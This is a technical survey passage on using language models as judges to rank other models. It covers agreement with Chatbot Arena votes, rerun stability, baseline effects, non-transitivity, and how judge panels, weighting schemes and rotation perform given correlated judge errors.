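An evaluator without human labels can check one judge's conclusion by repeating the comparison with a judge from another developer. Han and Kim used Chatbot Arena votes to test how far to trust that check, and how many verdicts a judge needs before its conclusion is stable. They registered four predictions before requesting the verdicts they would analyse:

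- Judges agree poorly with voters on single pairs (median kappa below 0.6) but rank models much as voters do (median tau above 0.8).
- A conclusion that judges from two different developers share is more likely to match the voters' conclusion than one judge's conclusion is.
- A judge needs at most twice as many verdicts as human votes to settle which of two models is better.
- Judges disagree with the voter on the same pairs more often than independent errors would produce.

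The votes covered nine models in 33 pairings. Each judge saw every pair of answers in both orders, and conflicting verdicts counted as ties. The last column gives the number of model pairs, out of 36, that the judge ordered differently from the voters:

| Judge | Kappa with votes | Tau with voters' ranking | Opposite order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.30 | 0.89 | 2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.27 | 0.89 | 2 |
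| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.22 | 0.67 | 6 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.20 | 0.67 | 6 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.05 | 0.17 | 15 |

Agreement on single pairs was low, as predicted, though partly because the sample contained no human ties, so every tie from a judge counted as a disagreement. The prediction about rankings failed, with a median tau of 0.67. But Flash-Lite and Haiku reproduced the voters' ranking almost exactly despite their low kappas, so the pattern that Han and Kim expected holds for some judges, though it isn't safe to assume it will hold for a new one.

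The two larger Claude models produced rankings further from the voters' than the two cheap judges at the top of the table did. For example, voters ranked Claude Opus 4 seventh of the nine models, while Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 both ranked it fourth. Han and Kim suggest that larger models may put more weight on correctness and less on presentation than casual voters do, but they did not test this. "Better aligned" here means closer to Arena's voters, who may be wrong.

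Han and Kim tested replication with the three cheap judges on the 23 pairings in which the votes clearly favoured one model. Haiku and Flash-Lite each agreed with the voters on 22 and were wrong on the same one, so checking one against the other did not catch the error. Luna reached a statistically significant conclusion on only 14 pairings and was right on seven. When Han and Kim also required one of the other judges to agree with Luna, eight conclusions remained, and seven were right.

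On average, 90% of replicated conclusions were right, compared with 80% for single judges. The prediction therefore held, but the whole gain came from filtering out Luna's mistakes, and this filtering left 15 of the 23 pairings with no conclusion. An evaluator without human labels would still notice that Luna and its partner rarely agreed, which would be a good reason to distrust one of them but would not show which one.

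The results on sample size fit the formula well. A good judge is less noisy than a single voter, so Haiku and Flash-Lite needed only 25 verdicts to find the voters' winner reliably in 22 of the 23 pairings, while eight of them took 50 or more human votes. But Opus did not settle on the voters' winner in eight pairings and Luna in 16, even with up to 100 verdicts each. Four of the five judges still met the prediction about sample size because it concerned only the median pairing.

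The fourth prediction also held. When all three cheap judges picked a winner, all three disagreed with the voter on 15.8% of pairs, compared with the 3.5% expected if their disagreements had been independent. Each pair had only one voter, though, and any sensible judge would have disagreed with a voter who made an odd choice.

Much of this depends on Luna, which ran with its reasoning switched off and might do better with it on. Han and Kim also dropped a sixth judge after seeing some of the results, they say for logistical reasons. With nine models, tau is a coarse measure. Each judge's tau could have come from random errors at that judge's error rate, so the evidence that the errors are systematic comes from the judges' preferences for particular developers' models.

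### Ten reruns and four judges

Single verdicts changed across Ayyagari's ten reruns, but the rankings mostly stayed the same. In each run, a judge compared ten models' answers with those of a fixed baseline. With Gemini 2.5 Pro as judge, the same models filled the top three and the top five in every run, and no model went from beating the baseline to losing to it. Two Llama models with win rates of 39.6% and 39.3% swapped places in four of the ten runs. With Claude Sonnet 4.5 as judge, the rankings were less stable, and the top three on Arena-Hard differed between the two runs in more than half of all pairs of runs.

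A ranking can be stable from run to run and still be imprecise, because a different set of prompts might have produced another order. To measure this, Ayyagari drew 20,000 new samples from the benchmark's prompts, used one run per prompt, and counted how often each model stayed ahead of the one ranked just below it. Ayyagari treated the two models as indistinguishable if the higher-ranked one stayed ahead in fewer than 95% of samples.

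With Gemini as the judge, six of the nine pairs of neighbouring models in the Arena-Hard ranking were indistinguishable, as were four of nine on AlpacaEval. Most of this uncertainty comes from the limited number of prompts. When Ayyagari averaged each judge's ten runs to remove its randomness, five to seven of the nine Arena-Hard pairs were still indistinguishable. Including that randomness made at most one more pair indistinguishable.

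Changing the judge had a larger effect than rerunning it. On Arena-Hard, two runs of the same judge had an average tau of 0.90 to 0.98, depending on the judge. These are the figures for different judges:

| Judges compared | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.64 | 0.96 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.42 | not available |
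| Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.78 | 0.91 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.56 | not available |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.78 | not available |

The rankings from Gemini and Sonnet 4.6 as judges have a correlation of 0.42, which means they put about 13 of the 45 model pairs in opposite orders. With only ten models, that correlation isn't clearly different from zero (p = 0.11).

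The low Arena-Hard figures, 0.42 and 0.64, are weak evidence of how far these judges disagree in normal use. Ayyagari capped answers at 2,048 tokens, which cut off about 13% of the Arena-Hard answers but hardly any on AlpacaEval. Gemini and Sonnet 4.5 rank the models almost identically on AlpacaEval, so their disagreement on Arena-Hard may largely reflect how each treats an unfinished answer. The baseline's answer also always came first, so differences in position bias could have contributed. Repeating the test with complete answers would give better evidence.

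Ayyagari also tested 15 orderings that people would expect, such as a newer model beating its predecessor. Gemini reproduced 12 of them in all ten runs, but only eight held for every judge in every run. One that failed was Gemini 2.5 Pro ranking above Alibaba's Qwen3-235B on Arena-Hard. Gemini was the only judge to rank them that way, which could be self-preference or another effect of the cut-off answers. The criterion is strict, since a single contrary run counts as a failure. If each judge's majority over the ten runs decides instead, ten of the 15 orderings hold.

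Ayyagari proposes several rules for publishing such rankings:

- Run the judge at least five times, with any caching by the provider switched off, and publish the scores from every run and how often verdicts changed.
- Treat neighbouring models as tied when resampling the prompts can't separate them.
- When presenting a new method, give the probability that it outscores its competitor.
- Use at least two judges from different families, or state that the result holds only for the named judge.

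The study's own results support the second and fourth rules better than the first. Five runs cost five times as much as one and reduce the smaller of the two sources of uncertainty. A developer who only wants a ranking would usually do better to spend the same money on new prompts.

### Rankings that depend on the baseline

Comparing every model with one baseline works only if verdicts are roughly transitive, meaning that a judge that prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. Non-transitive verdicts form a cycle, as in rock-paper-scissors. Suppose A beats B on 60% of prompts, B beats C on 60% and C beats A on 60%. The ranking then depends entirely on the baseline:

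| Baseline | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | C (60%) | A (50%) | B (40%) |
| B | A (60%) | B (50%) | C (40%) |
| C | B (60%) | C (50%) | A (40%) |

Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, looked for cycles, in which a judge prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, among 20 models on AlpacaEval's prompts. GPT-4 Turbo's preferences formed a cycle on 4% of prompts when the three models differed greatly in quality, and on 8.5% when they were similar. GPT-3.5 Turbo's did so on 21% to 23% of prompts, whether the models were similar or not. Position bias explains part of this, since cycles were more common where the judge's preferences changed with the order of the answers. But some of GPT-4 Turbo's cycles consisted entirely of preferences that stayed the same when the order changed.

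Newer judges vary in how often they violate transitivity. *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026), a dataset of preferences between long answers, reports rates of 4.7% for GPT-4o, 12.2% for Llama 4 and 15.3% for Gemini 2.5. The much lower rate that Zarei and colleagues found is based on few cases, because for some judges fewer than 165 of the 800 sets of summaries passed the order-swap test.

When Xu and colleagues averaged GPT-4 Turbo's preferences over all prompts, there were no longer any cycles in which three of the 20 models each beat the next. The win rates still weren't fully consistent. GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o tied when compared directly, but against Claude 3 Opus, GPT-4 Turbo won 72% of the time and GPT-4o won 68%. A leaderboard would therefore show the two models tied if its baseline were GPT-4 Turbo, but would show GPT-4 Turbo four points ahead if its baseline were Claude 3 Opus.

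Xu and colleagues then used each of the 20 models as the baseline in turn. Only 20% of the models kept the same place in all 20 rankings. On average, 61% of the models had the same place in a pair of rankings.

One proposed remedy is a round-robin tournament, in which the judge compares every model with every other and a Bradley–Terry model turns the results into a ranking. With a correction for length, this raised Kendall's tau with Chatbot Arena's ranking from 0.821 to 0.863. The number of model pairs ordered differently from Chatbot Arena fell from about 17 to 13 out of 190, a modest gain for ten times as many comparisons.

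Xu and colleagues also propose a shorter tournament called SWIM, which works somewhat like a binary search. It matches each new model with opponents close to its current estimated strength, so adding the twentieth model to a leaderboard takes five pairings instead of the 19 in a full round robin. In their tests without a length correction, SWIM performed almost as well as the round robin.

A round robin isn't always the best way to use a limited number of judgments. In *Re-evaluating Automatic LLM System Ranking for Alignment with Human Preference*, Gao, Liu and colleagues (2025) held the total number of judgments fixed and found that rankings came closer to Chatbot Arena's when they used more prompts with fewer comparisons on each.

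A baseline can also make a ranking less reliable simply by being too strong, because a prompt on which it beats every other model gives no information about how the others compare. Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues (2026), in *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection*, tried 22 models as the baseline on the 750 prompts of Arena-Hard v2.0. The strongest, OpenAI's o3, beat every other model on about 500 of them. With DeepSeek-V3 as judge, the ranking based on o3 had a tau of 0.82 with the ranking from the full round robin, compared with 0.96 for a mid-ranked baseline, Google's Gemma 3 27B. Some of the instability that Xu and colleagues attribute to non-transitivity may also come from such uninformative prompts.

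Wasted prompts also make close models harder to tell apart. Suppose one model does better than another on 55% of the prompts where their results against the baseline differ. Don-Yehiya and colleagues calculate that an evaluator needs 617 such prompts to detect the difference reliably. With o3 as the baseline, that takes about 1,370 prompts in total, nearly twice as many as the benchmark has. They recommend using a mid-ranked model as the baseline, or comparing every pair when there are only two or three models.

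They also conclude that the baseline matters about as much as the judge. The tau with Chatbot Arena's ranking differed by 0.18 between their best and worst judge, and by 0.18 to 0.31 between the best and worst baseline. This comparison is slightly biased toward a larger gap between baselines, because they tested 22 baselines and only five judges, and a larger group is more likely to include an extreme case.

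### When the order survives

Other studies found that changing the judge barely changes the ranking. In 2023, Li and colleagues had Auto-J score the answers of 53 open models on the AlpacaEval leaderboard and ranked the models by average score. The Spearman correlation between this ranking and GPT-4's was 0.97, even though the two judges disagreed on many individual pairs. Some of this agreement was expected because Auto-J was trained on examples of GPT-4's judgments. Auto-J also scored each answer separately for this ranking, so the correlation doesn't come from pairwise verdicts.

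*ARE-bench* (2026), which tests AI research agents, illustrates why a ranking can stay the same when the judge changes. Two judges, from DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen, each gave 9,874 pass-or-fail verdicts and agreed on 93%. Qwen was more lenient, passing 648 of the 715 cases on which they disagreed. If leniency raises every agent's score by a similar amount, the ranking doesn't change.

On a subset of tasks, the two judges' rankings of seven agents had a Spearman correlation of 0.964, meaning that exactly one pair of adjacent agents swapped places. On the benchmark's other measure, the correlation averaged 0.90 across three judges.

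*BenGER* (2026), a benchmark of reasoning about German law, reports the same pattern for 12 systems and six judges. The judges differed in strictness and so gave different average scores, but they ranked the systems in much the same order.

*Creativity Benchmark* (2025), which covers marketing ideas, found that changing the judge often reordered the models. The judges' rankings typically had a Spearman correlation of 0.35 or less with those of human panels. Marketing ideas have no correct answer, so their rankings may depend more on each judge's preferences.

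### Close models

These results are easier to reconcile when we consider how much the models differ in quality. A correlation across a wide range of models depends mostly on pairs that are easy to order. The 53 models in Auto-J's test make 1,378 pairs, and only 52 of those are neighbours in the ranking. If a judge swapped first place with second, third with fourth and so on, Spearman's correlation would still be 0.998. A correlation of 0.97 is therefore weak evidence that a judge can tell two similar models apart.

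Gao and colleagues tested that ability directly. They ranked 18 models with each of 12 judges and recalculated tau using only pairs of models whose Chatbot Arena ratings were close. They left out pairs that the human votes hadn't clearly separated. As they narrowed the allowed gap, tau fell sharply for almost every judge. With GPT-4o as judge on AlpacaEval's prompts, it fell by 25 points for models within about 40 rating points of each other, which means the share of pairs in the wrong order rose by about 12 percentage points.

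On Arena's rating scale, a 40-point gap means that people prefer the stronger model about 56% of the time, close to the 55% in the example of the even and lopsided judges. With that gap, the lopsided judge would rank the weaker model first. It would rank the stronger model first only if the gap were about 120 points or more.

*Beyond Memory Leaderboards* (2026), a benchmark of memory systems for scientific work, shows the same effect for scores on a ten-point scale. Four judges ranked the systems similarly, and people then compared pairs of answers without knowing which system had produced them. The table shows how often the human winner was also the answer that Gemini had scored higher:

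| Gap between Gemini's two scores | Agreement with the human winner |
|---|---|
| 0 to 2 points | 11 of 22 |
| 2 to 4 points | 9 of 10 |
| 4 points or more | 29 of 29 |

The counts are small, but with a narrow gap Gemini did no better than a coin toss.

For models this close, published accuracy figures are little help in choosing a judge. Gao and colleagues ranked their 12 judges on AlpacaFarm data in two ways, by accuracy on single pairs and by how well their verdicts reproduced the human ranking of the models. The two rankings of judges differed substantially. That would be expected if judges with similar accuracy divide their errors differently between the models, as the even judge at 80% and the lopsided one at 79% do. A more useful test is whether the judge can correctly rank a few models that people have already compared and that are as similar to each other as the developer's own.

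## What a panel of several judges adds

When one judge is unreliable, an obvious remedy is to ask several and take the majority verdict. Suppose three judges each pick the better answer 70% of the time and make their mistakes independently. All three are right on 0.7³ = 34.3% of pairs, and exactly two are right on 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 44.1%. The majority is therefore right on 78.4% of pairs. With five such judges, the majority would be right on 83.7% of pairs, and with nine, on 90.1%.

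### Condorcet's jury theorem

The French mathematician Nicolas de Condorcet published the general result in 1785. It concerns an odd number of voters choosing between two options, one of which is correct. If every voter is right with the same probability, above one half, and the votes are independent, then adding voters makes the majority more accurate, and its accuracy approaches 100%.

Language-model judges can violate each of these conditions. Allowing ties adds a third option, so three judges may give three different verdicts. Judges can also be right less than half the time, and a majority vote is then less accurate than a single judge. Auto-J was right on about a fifth of LLMBar's misleading Neighbor pairs. The majority verdict of three independent judges with that accuracy would be right only about 10% of the time.

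When judges differ in accuracy, a majority vote can also be less accurate than the best judge alone. Suppose one judge is right 90% of the time and two others 60%, all independently. The majority is right on only 79.2% of pairs, because the two weaker judges can outvote the best one.

The condition that causes the most trouble is independence. Judges are independent if, once we know which answer is better, learning that one judge got the pair wrong doesn't help us predict whether another did. Independent judges can still agree often, because accurate judges usually pick the same answer. Judges aren't independent if the same pairs are hard for all of them, or if they all favor long answers.

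### Three cheap judges against GPT-4

*Replacing Judges with Juries* (Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues, 2024) made panels popular. The researchers, who worked at the AI company Cohere, formed a panel from three small models by different developers: Cohere's Command R, Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku and OpenAI's GPT-3.5. They compared the panel with GPT-4 on six datasets, counting the question set HotpotQA twice because they used it in two forms.

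Five of the six datasets consist of factual questions. The judge saw a reference answer and one model's answer, and decided whether the model's answer was correct. The majority of the three judges decided the panel's verdict. This table gives Cohen's kappa with human raters on three of the sets:

| Judge | Natural Questions | TriviaQA | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.627 | 0.841 | 0.830 |
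| Command R | 0.734 | 0.902 | 0.815 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 0.749 | 0.894 | 0.873 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.726 | 0.859 | 0.833 |
| Panel of the three small models | 0.763 | 0.906 | 0.867 |

The panel beat GPT-4 on all three. It also beat its best member on two of them, by at most 0.014, but lost to Haiku on HotpotQA.

The prompt explains much of GPT-4's low kappa on Natural Questions. Verga and colleagues suspected that GPT-4 was using its own knowledge instead of just comparing each answer with the reference. When they told it not to "overthink", its kappa rose from 0.627 to 0.725, which removed nearly three quarters of the panel's lead.

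The sixth dataset is closest to this report's subject. Each judge compared models' answers with a baseline's on the 500 Arena-Hard prompts, using a five-grade scale, and the researchers averaged the three judges' grades. The panel's ranking had a Kendall's tau of 0.778 with Chatbot Arena's, compared with 0.667 for GPT-4 and 0.730 for GPT-3.5, the best single judge. Those values are consistent with a ranking of nine models. In that case, the panel ordered about four of the 36 model pairs differently from Chatbot Arena and GPT-4 about six, which is a small difference on which to base a general claim.

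The panel also reduced the effect of individual judges' preferences. On the harder form of HotpotQA, the gap between judge and human scores varied less across models for the panel (a standard deviation of 2.2 points) than for GPT-3.5 (6.1 points). As a judge on Arena-Hard, GPT-4 ranked another version of GPT-4 second, while human votes put it fourth.

The panel of three small models was seven to eight times cheaper than GPT-4 Turbo, so it didn't have to be much better to be worth using. Together, the three models cost $1.25 per million input tokens and $4.25 per million output tokens, compared with $10 and $30 for GPT-4 Turbo.

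### Majorities, averages and weights

A majority vote treats all judges alike and discards how strongly each one prefers its choice. Averaging grades keeps that information but gives a malfunctioning judge more influence. *RoPoLL* (Acharya, Pan and Verkhovsky) proves that under ordinary averaging a single corrupted judge can bias the panel's score without limit. Such a judge might give the same output every time or refuse to answer on safety grounds. The paper proposes an average that, like a median, resists outliers. A fixed scale limits the bias, but one of three judges on a five-grade scale can still shift the average by up to 1.33 grades, enough to change many verdicts.

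If the evaluator knows how accurate each judge is, weighted voting is better than either. With two options and independent errors, the best weight for a judge with accuracy p is log(p / (1 − p)). A judge with 90% accuracy gets a weight of 2.20 and one with 60% gets 0.41. In the example above, the two weaker judges have a combined weight of 0.81, so they can no longer outvote the strong one. The panel's accuracy rises from 79.2% to 90%, the same as using the strong judge alone.

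Evaluators usually don't know these accuracies. The Dawid–Skene method, which two statisticians published in 1979, estimates them from the votes alone:

1. Take the majority verdict on each item as a provisional answer.
2. Count how often each judge gives each verdict for each provisional answer. This yields an estimated error rate for every kind of mistake.
3. Use those error rates to recalculate how probable each answer is, so that judges with fewer apparent errors count for more.
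4. Repeat the last two steps until the estimates stop changing.

The method works when most judges are right on most items and make their mistakes independently. If three of five judges make the same mistake, the method treats their shared answer as correct and lowers its rating of the two judges that were right.

Another option is to remove weak judges before they vote. Chen, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-PRE*, gave seven candidate judges three tests that need no human labels. A good judge should give the same verdict when the answers swap places. It should prefer a plain answer to the question asked over a polished answer to a slightly different question. And it should be more confident when comparing a strong model with a weak one than when comparing two strong ones. These are the shares of pairwise verdicts that matched human labels:

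| Judge | Summaries | Open questions | Dialogue |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 alone | 73.7% | 78.2% | 80.9% |
| All seven judges | 74.0% | 75.4% | 74.1% |
| Panel after screening | 74.6% | 78.2% | 81.6% |

On dialogue, adding six weaker judges to GPT-4 lowered the score by almost seven points. Screening the judges recovered the loss, but the screened panel beat GPT-4 alone by less than one point on every task. On open questions, screening left only two judges, one of which was GPT-4. For a developer, the more useful finding from Chen and colleagues may be that cheaper versions of the panel came within about half a point of GPT-4 at a tenth of the cost.

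Newer methods weight judges more finely. *JudgeMoE* (2026) varies each judge's weight from example to example, so a judge could count for more on code than on poetry. *VoirDire* (2026) combined up to 20 open-weight judges and matched 62.4% of MT-Bench's human preferences, a modest improvement on the 61.3% matched by the best earlier method it tested.

### Estimating judge quality and model quality together

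When the aim is a ranking, the evaluator can put the judges' reliability into the Bradley–Terry model itself. If s_i is the logarithm of model i's strength, the usual version puts the probability that i beats j at σ(s_i − s_j), where σ is the same function as in the length correction. Qian, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Who can we trust?*, and Xu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge-Aware Ranking Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models without Ground Truth*, both add a number for each judge:

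P(judge k prefers i to j) = σ(γ_k · (s_i − s_j))

Here γ_k is the judge's discrimination, or how sharply it responds to a difference in strength. (Qian and colleagues write it as division by σ_k = 1/γ_k.) If i is stronger than j by 1, a judge with γ = 2 prefers i 88% of the time, and one with γ = 0.5 does so only 62% of the time. A judge with γ = 0 prefers each half the time, whatever their strengths. The fitting procedure estimates the strengths and discriminations together by maximizing the probability of the observed verdicts.

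This works without any correct answers because it uses how well each judge's verdicts fit one common ranking. A judge gets a low γ if its preferences are often circular (A over B, B over C, but C over A) or often contradict what most of the other judges prefer.

Qian and colleagues tested the idea with eight open models of 3 to 9 billion parameters, which compared summaries of news articles. They measured the rank correlation with human scores, averaged over four aspects of quality such as coherence and relevance. Averaging the judges' preferences gave 0.452. An ordinary Bradley–Terry model raised this to 0.494, and adding estimates of each judge's reliability raised it to 0.505. But the best single judge, Google's Gemma 2 9B, reached 0.504 on its own with an ordinary Bradley–Terry model. The full panel therefore did about as well as the best judge alone, which is still useful when nobody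 knows beforehand which judge is best.

Xu and colleagues applied their version to 20 Chatbot Arena models from 2023, using ten judges. The Spearman correlation with the human ranking was 0.970 when all judges counted equally and 0.996 when they were weighted by estimated reliability. The sum of squared rank differences fell from 40 to 6. GPT-4, which people ranked first, moved from third to first with the weighting. However, its lead was only 0.003, and the confidence interval for its score was more than 0.4 wide, so that correction could easily be luck.

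Their simulations are stronger evidence for modelling reliability. If the analyst ignores differences in judge quality, the estimated scores are biased. Collecting more verdicts then narrows the 95% confidence intervals around the wrong values, so they contain the true score less and less often. The judge-aware model's intervals contained the true score close to 95% of the time, although the simulated judges behaved exactly as that model assumes.

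A judge can have high discrimination without being correct, as Xu and colleagues point out. In Qian and colleagues' data, a judge's estimated reliability correlated at 0.72 with its actual performance on summaries, and at 0.90 with how rarely its preferences formed cycles, so the method mostly rewards consistency. If nine of ten judges favour longer answers, the common ranking will partly measure length, and the tenth judge will look unreliable because it ignores length. Xu and colleagues' model also assumes that judges make independent errors given the models' strengths and the judges' discriminations, and they leave shared biases to future work.

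### Spreading the judges over the prompts

Asking five judges about every pair costs five times as much as asking one. This is often unnecessary for a ranking or a win rate, because the evaluator needs the panel's average, not its verdict on each pair. *CyclicJudge* (Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues, 2026) proposes rotating the judges. The first judge takes the first prompt, the second takes the next, and so on, returning to the first judge after the last. With 500 prompts and five judges, each judge handles 100 prompts, for a total of 500 judgments.

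They worked with scores for single answers, and split the variation in those scores into parts. Some judges score a model higher than the panel as a whole does, and others score it lower. These offsets add up to zero over the whole panel. If the evaluator picks a judge at random each time, a lenient judge may by chance turn up more often than a strict one. In a strict rotation every judge appears equally often, so the offsets cancel. For n prompts and B judgments per prompt, the variance of a model's average score is

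- (σ_β² + σ_γ² + σ_ε²) / (nB) with a random judge each time,
- (σ_β² + σ_ε²) / (nB) with rotation,
- (K·σ_β² + σ_ε²) / (nB) when all K judges score each answer.

σ_β² is the variance between a model's answers to the same prompt, σ_γ² is the variance of the judges' offsets and σ_ε² is the remaining noise. (The choice of prompts adds the same amount in all three cases.) The last option is worse than rotation because five judgments of one answer reveal less about a model than one judgment of each of five answers.

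In the experiment, five models, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6, answered MT-Bench's questions and also served as the judges. For Gemini's answers, σ_β² was about 0, σ_γ² was 0.435 and σ_ε² was 0.661, so rotation cut the variance per judgment by 40%, from 1.096 to 0.661. Across the five models, the cut ranged from 27% to 40%.

Zhu and colleagues then checked how well each method reproduced the ranking from the complete set of scores, with five judgments per prompt:

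| Use of the five judgments | Kendall's tau with the full panel | Different model in first place |
|---|---|---|
| One judge scores everything | 0.66 | 51% |
| A random judge for each answer | 0.92 | 33% |
| All five judges score one answer | 0.94 | 27% |
| Five answers, judges in rotation | 0.96 | 20% |

Most of the improvement comes from using more than one judge. Rotation adds a smaller gain and requires only generating extra answers. First place changed so often because the three best models had close average scores, between 8.61 and 8.75 out of 10. On a benchmark of mental health conversations, where the models differed more clearly, a single judge picked a different winner 20% of the time, while all three methods that used several judges picked the same winner every time.

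Pairwise comparison cancels out a judge's general leniency, which applies equally to both answers, but not its preference for particular models, such as those related to it. Rotation should average out these preferences in the same way, provided that the judge assigned to a prompt sees its answers in both orders. Shuffling the prompts first also helps, because in a benchmark sorted by topic, one judge might otherwise get all the mathematics prompts.

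Rotation doesn't improve any single verdict. The target in this experiment was also the panel's own average, so if all five judges overrate long answers, rotating them reproduces that error.

### Nine judges, about two votes

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) measured how much judges' errors overlap, using nine models from seven developers, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.

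Kohli mainly used natural language inference, in which the judge reads two statements and decides whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. Kohli took 1,000 items from each of two such datasets, MNLI and SNLI. In a third dataset, AlphaNLI, the judge chooses which of two explanations better fits a situation. A hundred people had labelled each item, and Kohli treated their most common label as correct.

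For two judges, let w₁ and w₂ be the shares of items that each gets wrong and w₁₂ the share that both get wrong. The correlation between their errors is

φ = (w₁₂ − w₁w₂) / √(w₁(1 − w₁) · w₂(1 − w₂))

The correlation between two judges' errors, φ, is 0 if the errors are independent and 1 if the judges always fail on the same items. If two judges are each wrong on 30% of items, they are both wrong on 9% of items when their errors are independent and on 17% when φ = 0.391.

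The effective number of judges follows from a standard result about averages. The average of k independent votes has 1/k of the variance of a single vote. If the votes have an average correlation of φ, the variance is larger by a factor of 1 + (k − 1)φ. The panel is then only as precise as a smaller group of independent judges, whose size is

k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

On MNLI the average correlation φ over all 36 pairs of judges was 0.391, so the nine judges are equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 9 / 4.128 = 2.18 independent ones. With the same correlation, three judges would be equivalent to 1.68 independent ones and five to 1.95. Adding more judges could never raise this figure above 1/φ, or about 2.6.

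The formula describes the precision of an average. It doesn't directly give the accuracy of a majority, which depends on how the judges' errors coincide. Suppose three judges, each 70% accurate, give a single shared verdict on 39.1% of pairs and decide independently on the rest. Their φ is 0.391, and their majority is right 75.1% of the time, compared with 78.4% for independent judges.

Kohli's panel did worse than that kind of calculation suggests. The table includes a check on 1,000 pairs from RewardBench, a benchmark in which the judge picks the better of two chatbot answers and the correct choice is known:

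| | MNLI | SNLI | AlphaNLI | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effective number of judges | 2.18 | 2.35 | 2.48 | 1.99 |
| Majority of nine judges | 72.0% | 77.7% | 88.7% | 92.7% |
| Best single judge | 71.8% | 84.2% | 91.2% | 95.5% |
| Nine independent judges (simulated) | 94.0% | 91.7% | 96.3% | 99.5% |

The panel was 0.2 points ahead of the best judge on MNLI, or two items out of 1,000, and 2.5 to 6.5 points behind it on the other datasets. For the last row, Kohli kept each judge's error rates on easy, medium and hard items but drew each judge's errors independently of the other judges' errors.

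More sophisticated ways of combining the votes helped little. Dawid–Skene lowered accuracy on MNLI to 70.7% but raised it on AlphaNLI to 89.5%, closing 11% of the gap to the simulated panel, the best result of any stable method. Weighting the judges by their measured accuracy, which requires correct answers, gained 0.2 points on MNLI and nothing on the other three sets. A scheme that also accounted for the correlations closed 21% of the gap on RewardBench but was less accurate than a plain majority vote on AlphaNLI.

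Different instructions didn't make the errors more independent either. Rewording the prompt, reversing the order of the labels or raising the temperature left the effective number between 2.15 and 2.18. When Kohli asked the judges to reason step by step, the effective number fell to 1.94 and the panel's accuracy to 69.2%.

These figures may not carry over directly to comparisons of chat answers, because most of the data is sentence classification and RewardBench is the only pairwise test. On RewardBench, all nine judges leaned towards the first answer. Kohli randomised the order but doesn't report judging each pair in both orders, so a shared position bias may account for some of the correlation there.

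The other reason is that a third of the inference items came from those on which people disagreed most. When 100 people split almost evenly on an item, judges that all choose the slightly less popular reading count as making the same mistake, though it is hardly a mistake. This probably makes the simulated 94% an unrealistic target. But it doesn't fully explain the correlation, because on the MNLI items where at least 80% of people agreed, the nine judges were still worth only 2.67 independent ones. Kohli estimates that ten human labels were worth 4.0 to 5.8 independent ones, so human panels also fall short of the theorem, but by less.

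### More judges and more developers

A larger panel doesn't solve the problem. Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, gave the same three inference tasks to 32 models and found an effective number of judges between 1.97 and 2.23. The panel reproduced the full spread of human opinion as accurately as 2.3 randomly chosen people would on MNLI, 3.8 on SNLI and 3.4 on AlphaNLI. Extrapolating to an unlimited number of similar judges raised these figures only to 2.4, 4.0 and 3.7.

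Evidence is mixed for the usual advice to choose judges from different developers. In Kohli's panel, errors correlated at about 0.44 for two models from the same developer and 0.39 for models from different developers. The three most similar pairs all combined models from different developers, and the highest correlation was between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro (0.60). *SynthAVE* (2026), which uses judges to check labels for online shopping data, found a clearer difference, with correlations of 0.53 within a family and 0.34 between families. Much of its panel consisted of the same models with different prompts, and those variants added little.

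Choosing judges from different developers is at least a reasonable safeguard against favouritism. Awuni and colleagues found that judges favour models from their own family, and these biases partly cancel if each family in a comparison has one judge on the panel. For errors that models from all developers share, it makes more sense to test candidate judges on a labelled sample and choose those whose errors overlap least.

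Li and colleagues started with the five or seven most accurate of their judges and replaced up to two of them to make the panel's errors more varied. In all eight cases they found a panel that had more varied errors and was also slightly more accurate, by 0.1 to 1.1 percentage points. The models they removed ranked among the top six individually, and the ones they added ranked 15th or lower. Weaker judges could improve the panel because the strongest ones were duplicating each other's errors. But Li and colleagues chose and scored these panels on the same 1,000 items, so the gains, which amount to one to eleven items, may be partly luck.

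### The average judge, the best judge and the judge one would have picked

Kohli's results are compatible with those of Verga and colleagues, though they seem to conflict. Kohli's nine judges had an average accuracy of 67.5% on MNLI, and the panel scored 72.0%, so voting was 4.5 points better than picking a judge at random but no better than picking the best one. Kohli writes that the results differ because the 2024 study compared its panel with the average judge. That isn't quite right, because Verga and colleagues list every member separately, and their panel narrowly beat the best of them on two of three question sets. Their members were close in quality, which gives voting the best chance of beating all of them.

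Other recent results are mixed. *SynthAVE*'s 21 judge configurations were equivalent to only about 2.6 independent ones, yet the panel beat every member, so a panel can help even when its effective number of judges is low. In *LLMAdBench* (2026), where people compared chatbot answers containing advertisements, a majority of eight judges matched human preferences 47.9% of the time in one test and 50.4% in another. The best single judges scored 48.1% and 50.3%. A small model fine-tuned on human preferences did better than the panel. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), the median of three language-model judges never beat the most accurate judge and trailed it by up to 12.8 points.

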